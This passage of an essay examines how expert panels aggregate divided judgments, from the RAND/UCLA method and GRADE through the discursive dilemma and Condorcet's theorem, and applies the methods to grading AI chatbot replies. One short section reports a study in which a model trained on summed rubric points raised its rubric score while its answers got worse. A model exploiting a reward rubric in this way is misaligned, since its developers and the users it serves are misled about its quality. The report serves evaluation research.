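Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed their method in the 1980s to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients did not need. Clinical trials rarely covered patients in enough detail to show which of them needed a procedure, so the researchers combined the trial evidence with expert judgment. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes each step.

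The researchers first review the evidence and list "indications", which are detailed descriptions of types of patient. One indication might specify how severe a patient's chest pain is, which arteries are diseased and how risky surgery would be. Lists have ranged from about 200 to over 3,000 indications.

A panel has 7 to 15 members, and the earliest panels had nine. Members first work alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. For each indication, they rate the treatment from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the expected benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They ignore cost and imagine an average patient in an average hospital. A 5 can mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that the expert cannot judge.

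The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member gets a sheet showing how many experts gave each score, with only their own score marked. The moderator focuses on the widest splits and asks whether members were picturing different patients. If so, the panel can rewrite the list, for example by separating patients with a negative stress test from those with an inconclusive one. Members then rate every indication again individually, and the moderator does not press them to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up splits caused by tiredness or misunderstanding, so that those that remain reflect real clinical disagreement.

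Finally, the researchers take the median, or middle, rating. A treatment with a median of 7 to 9 is appropriate, 4 to 6 is uncertain, and 1 to 3 is inappropriate. But if the panel is divided, they classify the treatment as uncertain whatever its median.

### When a panel counts as divided

Under the classic definition, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. One or two dissenters cannot block a verdict, whereas they could if the panel had to be unanimous.

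The median alone would be a poor guide to a divided panel. If five members give an 8 and four give a 2, the median is 8. If one of the five switches to a 2, the median falls to 2, and the treatment goes straight from appropriate to inappropriate. Under the disagreement rule, the treatment is uncertain in both cases.

A European panel of 14 experts considered endoscopy, an examination of the digestive tract with a camera, for patients with unusual chest pain but normal heart tests. For patients whose acid reflux treatment had failed, the experts agreed that endoscopy was appropriate, with a median rating of 8. For patients whose treatment had worked, eight experts gave ratings of 1 to 3 and five gave a 7 or 8. The median was 3, which would normally make endoscopy inappropriate, but it was classed as uncertain because the experts were split.

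"Uncertain" can therefore apply both when every panelist gives a 5 and when the panel splits between 2 and 8, and readers can tell these cases apart only from the full set of ratings.

Panels of 8 to 10 members use the nine-member threshold. Panels of 11 to 13 need four ratings at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. These steps are uneven, since three members are 38% of a panel of eight but only 30% of a panel of ten. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a formula for panels of any size. It uses P30 and P70, the ratings below which roughly 30% and 70% of the panel fall. The panel disagrees if:

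P70 − P30 > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P30 + P70) / 2|

The left side measures how far apart the middle ratings are. The right side is the limit, which rises as those ratings move away from 5, the centre of the scale. A panel that leans strongly one way therefore needs a wider spread to count as divided. Fitch and colleagues give two examples with 12 experts:

| Ratings | Classic definition | P70 − P30 | Limit | Formula |
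|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from 1 to 3, four at 6, two higher | No disagreement | 3.7 | 3.63 | Disagreement |
| Eight from 1 to 3, four at 7 or 8 | Disagreement | 3.5 | 3.78 | No disagreement |

In the second case, the median is 3, so the treatment is inappropriate under the formula and uncertain under the classic definition. Fitch and colleagues prefer the formula's result because two-thirds of the experts rated it at the low end. On a contested normative question, a third of the panel may be too many to overrule. In early tests, though, the two definitions gave different results for only 96 of 5,566 indications.

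AI developers usually have far fewer experts. With three experts, the equivalent of the classic threshold is one rating at each end of the scale. The table shows how often a panel would count as divided if its members were picked at random and always rated at one end or the other.

| Split in the profession | Nine experts, three needed at each end | Three experts, one needed at each end |
|---|---|---|
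| 90 to 10 | 5% | 27% |
| 80 to 20 | 26% | 48% |
| 70 to 30 | 53% | 63% |
| 50 to 50 | 82% | 75% |

A panel of three would abstain on more than a quarter of the questions on which 90% of the profession agrees. It would also abstain whenever one member accidentally selected an answer far enough from the one they intended.

Some evidence suggests that the verdicts RAND/UCLA panels do give are sound. In 1984, when only one randomised trial had tested surgery to clear the arteries in the neck, a panel rated the procedure. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. Ratings are less stable where evidence is thin. Three randomly assigned panels agreed well about heart procedures but much less about hysterectomy. A panel's mix of specialties also affects its ratings.

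### Conditional recommendations and suspended rulings

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a standard system for rating evidence and recommendations. A GRADE panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that one option's benefits outweigh its harms. When it is less sure, it can make a conditional recommendation, often worded "we suggest". A conditional recommendation means most informed patients would probably choose the option but many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. This gives patients more guidance than a rating of "uncertain", because the panel still names the option it prefers. But it doesn't show that the panel was split, since a unanimous panel may also recommend conditionally when evidence is weak or patients' priorities vary.

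GRADE panels can also decline to recommend anything. In 2008 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes guidelines on life-threatening infections, made a recommendation only if at least half the voters favoured an option and fewer than a fifth preferred the alternative. Two opponents on a panel of nine would be enough to block a recommendation under this rule, whereas a RAND/UCLA panel with the same split could still reach a verdict.

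Jurists in Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, call a question left open *mauquf*, or suspended. *Lembaga Fatwa Keagamaan di Indonesia*, a study of Indonesian fatwa bodies, lists three opinions within the organisation on bank interest: it is forbidden, it is doubtful, or the question is suspended. Muhammadiyah, another large Muslim organisation, firmly ruled that interest is forbidden.

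This is only a partial parallel to the RAND/UCLA rule. On bank interest, suspension was one of the competing opinions and did not follow automatically from the split. Jurists may also suspend a question because they have found no text that answers it, much as a doctor may give a 5 because they cannot judge. A reader who sees only "suspended" does not know whether to expect an answer after more study or a lasting dispute.

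### When a model says "I don't know"

AI models also abstain, usually because they lack knowledge. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) recorded how each of the four main Sunni schools answers 120 questions about Islamic law, in Arabic and English. To test abstention, they gave three models 12 of these questions for each school in each language. The prompt named the school and told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, or it would go to jail. A stricter version added further warnings.

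How often the models abstained depended heavily on the language of the question and the wording of the prompt. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o never abstained in English and got about 45% wrong. The stricter prompt made GPT-4o abstain more often in English, but it cut the abstention rate of Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, from 25% to 4%. All three models are old, and each percentage is based on only 48 answers.

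Gemini made few mistakes in Arabic because it answered hardly any of the questions. When it had to answer all of them, only 23% of its answers were completely wrong, so it probably withheld many answers that would have been at least partly right.

These results are weak evidence of how a model handles a dispute between experts. One of the 120 questions is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools say the law prescribes it, and the Hanafi and Maliki schools say it does not. Atif and colleagues name a school in the prompt, as Elmahjub and colleagues did, so a model should abstain only if it does not know that school's answer. If a user names no school, a model that knows all four rulings should answer that they differ rather than "I don't know".

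### Grading agreed and disputed replies separately

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the RAND/UCLA rule. Its system grades how human a chatbot sounds in open-ended conversation. Three experts rate each reply as fatally flawed (0), poor (1) or good (2). An AI judge has to match the experts where all three agree, but its verdict only has to be reasonable where they differ. For example, one expert may find a brief reply cold, while another sees it as respecting the user's boundaries.

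AI agents wrote a rubric and kept revising it until a judge using it gave mostly the same scores as the experts. The agents used only 200 replies that the experts had rated unanimously, so they had no reason to fit the rubric to one side of a dispute. The experts then rated 712 new replies and agreed on 364 of them (51.1%). When the judge compared pairs of these 364 replies, it matched the experts' preference, including ties, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods.

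For disputed replies, Lin and colleagues give two worked examples but no score. In one, the experts gave a 0, a 1 and a 2, so any of the three possible ratings would have matched one of theirs. In the other, the judge objected that the chatbot had made a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor, a problem none of the experts had mentioned. That is a good reason not to confine the judge to the experts' verdicts, but without a definition of "reasonable", nobody can tell when the judge has failed.

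### The model still has to reply

When a RAND/UCLA panel abstains, a doctor and patient decide. A chatbot has nobody to pass the question to, and training it only on items the experts agree on leaves it without guidance from the panel on how to answer the disputed ones.

Similarly, the judge in *GrowLoop* uses a rubric drawn only from unanimous ratings to score every reply in a test of 500 conversations. The 712 replies came from a sample of those conversations, so experts would probably disagree about roughly half the replies in the whole test.

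The best reply to this objection is that a panel can decline to settle a dispute and still decide what the model should do about it. The RAND/UCLA method has a precedent for this. After finding a treatment appropriate, a panel may vote on whether it is also necessary, meaning that doctors must offer it. Everyone knows before the vote that if members are divided, the treatment will count as appropriate but not necessary, so doctors may offer it but need not.

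By default, a chatbot could say that experts disagree, give the main reason on each side and ask what matters most to the user. The developer would reward that reply directly. Asking questions matters because some disputes depend on details the user has left out. Atif and colleagues likewise think abstention alone is not enough in complex areas such as finance, where a competent system would ask for the missing information.

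This default would not suit someone who has just mentioned self-harm, who does not need an account of how psychiatrists differ. In such cases, the panel could require something all its members accept, such as giving the crisis line somewhere in the reply.

A developer also has to stop the model from using abstention to avoid every difficult question. On questions where the panel agrees, an evaluation could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). The developer can set how cautious the model should be by choosing k. With k = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3, when it is more than 75% sure.

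### Keeping disputed cases in the test

Excluding disputed items may remove the hardest questions from an evaluation. *GrowLoop* excluded almost half the replies from its comparison. In a mental health test, many of the excluded items could concern suicide and self-harm, which produced some of the widest disagreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. A developer might benefit from recruiting experts who disagree about the replies its model handles badly.

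Researchers who use RAND/UCLA ratings avoid much of this problem by keeping uncertain cases in the total. When they check hospital records, they report the shares of procedures that were appropriate, uncertain and inappropriate. Suppose a panel finds 70 of a chatbot's 100 replies acceptable and 10 unacceptable, and is divided on the other 20. If the developer drops the disputed replies, the chatbot scores 88%. Reporting all three figures shows that the panel approved only 70% of the replies and was divided on 20%.

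The developer can still grade the disputed replies on points that the experts agree about, such as whether the chatbot invented a crisis number.

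## One divided panel under each procedure

The institutions described so far would report the same panel's judgments very differently. In an invented example, nine experts rate an AI model's answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 9 (excellent), and any rating above 5 counts as a vote to accept it. The ratings are 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, so six experts accept the answer and three reject it.

### One set of ratings, seven results

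The ratings add up to 54, so the mean is 6.0, a score no panelist gave. The median is 7. If the panel must agree on one statement, it cannot state whether the answer is acceptable. Under majority rule, the answer passes six votes to three, with the three dissents attached.

The Rabbinical Assembly's law committee approves a position with six votes out of 25, or 24%. On a panel of nine, 24% is 2.16 votes, so a position needs three, and both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are approved. A RAND/UCLA panel would call the answer uncertain, because at least three experts are at each end of the scale. The soft label is six out of nine, or 0.67.

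Now suppose nine other experts all rate a different answer 6. This lukewarm panel has the same mean as the divided one, but none of its members object to the answer or like it much.

| Rule | Divided panel | Nine ratings of 6 | What the rule keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | Some influence for every rating | The split |
| Median | 7 | 6 | The middle expert's score | How bad the dissenters think the answer is |
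| Consensus | No statement | Acceptable | Assurance that no expert objects | Any guidance on disputed answers |
| Majority with dissents | Acceptable, 6 to 3 | Acceptable, 9 to 0 | A verdict, the vote and the objections | The minority's influence on the verdict |
| 24% threshold | Both verdicts stand | Only "acceptable" stands | Both positions | Which position has more support |
| RAND/UCLA | Uncertain | Uncertain | A warning not to rely on a verdict | Whether experts are split or lukewarm |
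| Soft label | 0.67 | 1.00 | The share on each side | The reasons and the strength of each view |

Only the mean and the RAND/UCLA rule give the same result for both panels. A developer who sees "6.0" or "uncertain" twice might treat the two answers alike, although one probably just needs better writing and the other needs someone to find out what three experts object to.

The lukewarm panel's results also depend on the pass mark. If only ratings of 7 or more counted as acceptance, its soft label would fall from 1.00 to 0. The divided panel's results would stay the same, since nobody on it gave a 4, 5 or 6. A developer who stores only the soft label cannot check how much the pass mark mattered.

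### How much depends on one expert

If the dissenter who gave a 3 had given a 4, the RAND/UCLA verdict would change from uncertain to appropriate, because only two ratings would remain at the low end. That expert would still reject the answer. The Madrid formula for panels of any size gives "appropriate" even without this change, because the gap between the panel's 30th and 70th percentiles is 3.4, below the limit of 4.3 for such a lopsided panel. The minority can therefore block a verdict of "appropriate" under the classic definition, which *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* describes as the most widely used, but not under the formula.

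The 24% threshold is just as sensitive. If one dissenter switched to accepting the answer, only two votes for rejection would remain, too few to meet the threshold. Two of the six supporters would have to switch to reverse the majority verdict.

Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the mean gives experts a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the developer uses only answers that average at least 6. The dissenter who thinks the answer deserves a 3 can give it a 1 instead, which lowers the mean to 5.8 and blocks the answer. The median stays at 7 no matter how low the dissenters score the answer. But it would also be 7 if the three dissenters had only mild reservations and gave the answer a 6, so it doesn't show how strongly they object.

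Averaging also assumes that all steps on the scale are equal, while the median uses only the order of the scores. If the experts meant their scores only as a ranking, the developer could just as well square them, which preserves their order. The divided panel would then average 43.1 and the lukewarm panel 36, instead of tying. Stretching the low end of the scale, on the grounds that a harmful answer is far worse than a mediocre one, would put the divided panel behind.

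The median can be a very good estimate of a fact. Dietrich and List cite an experiment, published by Francis Galton in 1907, in which about 800 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided its members judge independently, are similar to one another, and are each less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low. Like Condorcet's result on majority voting, this proof assumes that there is a true value to find. If there is none, a weaker argument for the median is that one majority of the panel thinks it is not too high and another thinks it is not too low.

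### When every criterion passes and the answer fails

Panels that use a rubric also vote on reasons, which exposes them to the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three experts agree that an answer is acceptable only if it is accurate and respects the user's choice.

| | Accurate? | Respects the user's choice? | Acceptable? | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
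| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |

Grading the rubric item by item gives the answer full marks, although two of the three experts reject it. Averaging the experts' own rubric scores gives 0.67, which still looks like a pass. The share of experts who accept the answer is 0.33.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general form of the paradox the discursive dilemma. In their more extreme example, three employees will give up a pay rise to fund a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the plan. Similarly, if ten experts each thought an answer failed a different one of ten criteria, the answer would pass every criterion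 by nine votes to one, but all ten experts could find it unacceptable.

The risk depends on the length of the rubric. Suppose each of three experts passes each criterion 80% of the time, independently, and accepts an answer only if it meets them all. With two criteria, about 10% of answers would pass every criterion by majority vote and still be rejected by most of the panel. With ten criteria, about 30% would. Real rates are probably lower, since experts tend to notice the same faults and few would insist on every item in a long list.

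### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers panels of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that combined claim. Each expert takes a position on every claim, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept. The panel's collective judgments must meet the same standards.

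The rule that produces those collective judgments has to satisfy three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of such experts.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result if the experts swap their judgments, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: it treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same result.

No rule satisfies all three conditions and always meets the standards. The three experts in the table show why. Two accept "the answer is accurate", two accept "it respects the user's choice", and two accept "it does not do both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes can matter, so the panel must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. If the panel rejects them all, it rejects "it does not do both" and so must hold that the answer does both. That implies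 the answer is accurate, which the panel has also rejected.

Under the theorem, some panels can still vote by majority without contradicting themselves. This is guaranteed if an odd number of experts can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The panel then adopts the middle expert's views. For example, if Expert 3 had thought the answer failed on both counts, the panel would have found it accurate but not respectful of the user's choice, and so unacceptable.

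The same difficulty arises with numerical scores. Dietrich and List describe three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each economist's total is the product of the other two figures. The panel's medians are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which implies a total of €2,756 billion, but the median total is €2,900 billion. The average total also differs from the product of the other two averages. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for scores on three or more linked questions.

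The average scores for the parts would be consistent with the average overall score if the overall score were a weighted sum of the parts, as it is in a points-based rubric. The three experts in the table don't score this way, because they think accuracy cannot make up for ignoring the user's choice.

### Points that make up for a failure

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward signal. The first added up the weights of the criteria an answer met, much as HealthBench does. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so meeting four optional criteria counted for more than meeting one essential criterion. In the second, an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Models trained with the single score did best overall, though Gunjal and colleagues note that a weighted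 sum is easier to interpret.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how adding up points affected a small model trained on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

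The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, so that an answer earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss, and scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% had no effect on the score. The experiment shows that a model in training can exploit a rubric that lets minor points make up for a serious failure. It does not involve a split among experts, because the verdicts came from an AI judge.

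### Voting on the criteria, on the whole answer, or on both

A panel can vote only on the criteria and deduce the verdict from the results. This gives up systematicity, because the verdict no longer depends on how many experts support it. In the three-expert case, the answer passes. The method suits a developer who has to explain verdicts and apply the same reasons to later answers. But List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which claims should be the premises. Experts who disagree about values may not accept the same list of criteria.

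Voting on criteria also rewards tactical votes. Expert 2 thinks the answer is accurate but wants it rejected for ignoring the user's choice. By voting "no" on accuracy as well, Expert 2 can make that criterion fail and get the answer rejected.

If the panel votes on the answer as a whole, the answer fails, as most of the experts think it should. But no single fault has majority support, and the verdict does not show the developer what to fix. The Jewish law committee reduces this problem by voting on whole papers, which tie each conclusion to its reasons.

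Consensus and RAND/UCLA panels can leave a question undecided, which rules out contradictions if the majority required to decide is large enough. According to a result List and Pettit cite, a panel deciding k claims must require more than (k − 1)/k of its members to support each one. A panel of nine deciding two criteria and a verdict would need seven votes for each of the three claims. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so with a verdict added, all nine experts would have to agree on every claim.

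There is some evidence that whole-answer judgments contain information that rubrics miss. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they used an itemised rubric, the document meant to be better scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. Comparisons also took less than half as long. However, the documents meant to be better were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length.

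An individual expert's views on the parts may not match their view of the whole either. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, studied eight physicians who had rated surgery to clear the arteries in the neck for 45 types of patient. The physicians also estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke, with and without the operation. McClellan and Brook used these estimates to calculate how appropriate the surgery should be. The results correlated significantly and positively with the physician's own ratings for only two of the eight. The dilemma arises even when every expert is consistent, and inconsistencies like these make it even less safe to infer a verdict from votes on criteria.

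For these reasons, developers who store both kinds of vote should usually use the verdict on the whole answer as the label and the votes on criteria to diagnose what went wrong. They can send an answer back to the panel when its verdict conflicts with the votes on criteria. If all the experts consider a criterion essential, such as never describing methods of self-harm, the rubric should fail any answer that breaks it, no matter how many points the answer earns on other criteria.

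A US medical panel shows how useful the full record can be. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), advisers to the US drug and device regulator voted on a device that treats high blood pressure by acting on nerves around the kidneys. They voted 13 to 0 that it was safe and 7 to 6 that it was effective. On whether its benefits outweighed its risks, they tied 6 to 6 with one abstention, and the chair broke the tie by voting no. A member could consistently think that the device was safe and worked but did too little good to justify the procedure, so this is not a strict case of the dilemma. Still, someone who saw only the final vote would not have known that every voting member considered the device safe, and the first two votes alone would have led them to expect the panel to favour it.

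## Whether a split means error, missing information or different standards

### One split rate, two explanations

A developer can see where a panel split from a complete record of votes, but the right response depends on why it split. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a rate that either error or different standards could produce. If every case had one correct verdict and each physician independently missed it 13% of the time, two physicians would differ on 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%, of cases. If instead nobody made mistakes but the profession was evenly divided between two standards on 45% of cases, two physicians picked at random would differ on half of those, or 22.5% of all cases.

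If the splits come from independent mistakes, the developer should hire more physicians and take the majority. If they come from two standards, majority labels would erase a view that half the profession holds, and it would be better to keep both rulings or give none. The physicians may also have pictured different patients. The case for seeking agreement is strongest then, because a short conversation may reveal the missing detail.

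### When a majority finds the right answer

Voting corrects errors under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem: one right answer, and independent experts who are each more likely than not to find it. If each of three experts is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers a unanimous correct vote, and the second covers the three ways exactly two experts can be right. With p = 0.7, the result is 0.784.

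The size of the majority matters too. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a majority of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. If neither answer was more likely at the start, each vote for the minority cancels one for the majority, and only the margin counts. The odds that the majority is right are then (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power of the margin, where p is each adviser's chance of being right.

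On a panel of three, a two-to-one verdict is therefore right 70% of the time, as often as one expert working alone. A unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time, but training on plain majority labels gives both verdicts the same weight.

A question can have a right answer even when experts split on it. Three independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will disagree on 63% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues find that among 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent about 61% of the time, although the majority is almost certainly correct. Unanimity can also mislead. The three experts will all be wrong on 2.7% of questions if they judge independently, but on 30% if they all repeat the same textbook.

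When a question has no single right answer, a majority vote shows only which standard is more common. If 60% of psychiatrists hold one standard and 40% another, a random panel of 101 has about a 98% chance of favouring the more common one. A larger panel would estimate that split more precisely, but it wouldn't give the 40% a reason to think they were mistaken.

### Three psychiatrists, eight scales

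Jafari and colleagues' study of chatbot replies is the most detailed evidence that experts can split because their standards differ. Four AI models wrote 90 replies each, and three psychiatrists gave 8,640 ratings without knowing which model had written which reply. Despite 90 minutes of joint practice, inter-rater reliability was poor on every scale.

| Scale | Reliability (ICC) | Expert A's average | Expert B's average | Expert C's average |
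|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

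Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 on boundaries. Random carelessness would not produce such a steady pattern. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Expert A focused on harm, Expert B on keeping users engaged, and Expert C on culture and development, saying that a reply that suits one community might be completely wrong for another.

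The experts also differed in how closely their scores for empathy and boundaries moved together. The correlation was 0.90 for Expert B but 0.05 for Expert C, partly because Expert C's boundaries score hardly ever changed.

Disagreement was widest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. This was 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and lowest, at 0.46, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The psychiatrists may tolerate different levels of risk, or they may have had to guess more about a user in crisis, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

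### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues describe their harm scales in opposite ways. In the rubric the experts saw beside every reply, 5 is the best score and means no foreseeable harm, but in the discussion of the results, a higher score means more harm. On the second reading, Expert C considered the replies more dangerous and less helpful than the other two experts did, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign of a coherent outlook.

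The rubric's direction is much more plausible. If 5 meant the most harm, all three psychiatrists would have judged the average reply likely to cause serious decline or death. Jafari and colleagues also combine the harm scores with the others when they rank the experts from lenient to strict, which makes sense only if 5 is good.

Expert C therefore found the replies less harmful than the other two experts did, but gave the lowest scores on five of the other six scales. A harmless reply can still fail the user, so these judgments are compatible. But they are evidence against the suggestion that Expert C marked the replies down because they seemed dangerous. The overall averages also understate the disagreement. Without the harm scales, the gap between Experts A and C grows from 0.55 points to nearly 0.9.

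### How far the psychiatrists' results reach

Three experts are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, and all three trained in the United States. Each expert rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The interviews came after the ratings, so the experts could have found good reasons for scores they gave on impulse. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replications.

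A better rubric might also have removed some of the disagreement. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that when Spring Health first tried out its suicide-risk test, clinicians matched one another on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the question. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, all three clinicians agreed on 75% of items. The rating categories had changed between the two rounds, so the rubric alone may not explain the improvement. Still, low agreement on a new rubric doesn't prove that experts will keep disagreeing, even about suicide.

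### What divides physicians in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas studied far more experts, and their result seems to point the other way. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts, which means the typical physician's pass rate was only about seven percentage points from the average. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was unexplained.

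The unexplained 81.8% doesn't measure disagreement alone. It also includes real differences between good and bad replies, even where every physician agrees about them, because the statistical model has no separate term for the reply. The other published figures allow a rough estimate of agreement. Physicians said a criterion was met 77% of the time, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 35% of the time. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22.5% of the time. This gives an alpha of about 0.36, which is higher than the 0.147 that Jafari and colleagues found across all their scales but far below the usual minimum of 0.67.

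Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for features that predicted a split. For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had noted whether the conversation left something uncertain, and why.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55. Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, plausible range 0.82 to 1.25). A developer could therefore prevent some splits by writing fuller test cases, but the gain would be limited because these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

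"Medical ambiguity" here means that the question has no settled medical answer. Doctors who recognise this can still agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence about contested normative questions, where doctors disagree about what a good reply should do.

### Why the two studies seem to clash

One reason is that a single strict psychiatrist supplies a third of the ratings on a panel of three, while one strict physician among 186 hardly affects the total. Another is that the 2.4% captures only general strictness, so a physician who is demanding about emergency referrals and relaxed about hedging can look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's standard vary by criterion, about half of the 15.8% attributed to the criterion moved to these individual differences. That is roughly 8% of the variation, more than three times the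 share due to general strictness.

The choice of scale also matters, because yes-or-no verdicts show a difference in strictness only when the pass mark separates the experts' scores. Expert A's score of 4 and Expert C's score of 2 would give different verdicts at a pass mark of 3, but both would pass at 2.

The most important difference is probably in the questions. OpenAI kept only criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, which removed many disputes about standards before anyone graded a reply. Jafari and colleagues used broad scales for matters such as empathy and the proper role of a chatbot, which left much more to dispute. Even within HealthBench, physicians split slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgment.

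The choice of statistical model can also affect how a split is explained. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed human labels under different assumptions about what counts as an error. When each item was assumed to have one true label, ambiguity in the text appeared to be the main source of error. When each annotator's labels were compared with their own later assessment, disagreement mostly reflected stable differences between annotators.

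The psychiatrists' ratings show that one expert's consistent standard can account for most of the disagreement on a scale. In the HealthBench verdicts, missing context splits many physicians, even on criteria they broadly accept. No expert in either dataset judged the same reply twice, so neither can show how much of the remaining disagreement is random.

### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

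Some ratings may not express a standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research from the 1960s, in which people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway to be cooperative. Others form a view on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

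Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets of ratings by members of the public. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and a chatbot offers help. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

In one dataset, researchers found 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these pairs to raters having no real preference and 14 to raters forming preferences on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these figures do not show how common either problem is.

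They also found that excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent for that reason alone.

An unstable opinion can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who prefers reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. Collecting more random answers to a greeting, by contrast, would reveal nothing about anyone's values.

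Experts can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Psychiatrists may be just as inconsistent about chatbots, which few have long experience with. Expert C's scores for boundaries, however, seem to reflect a stable opinion.

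### Why AI safety researchers disagreed

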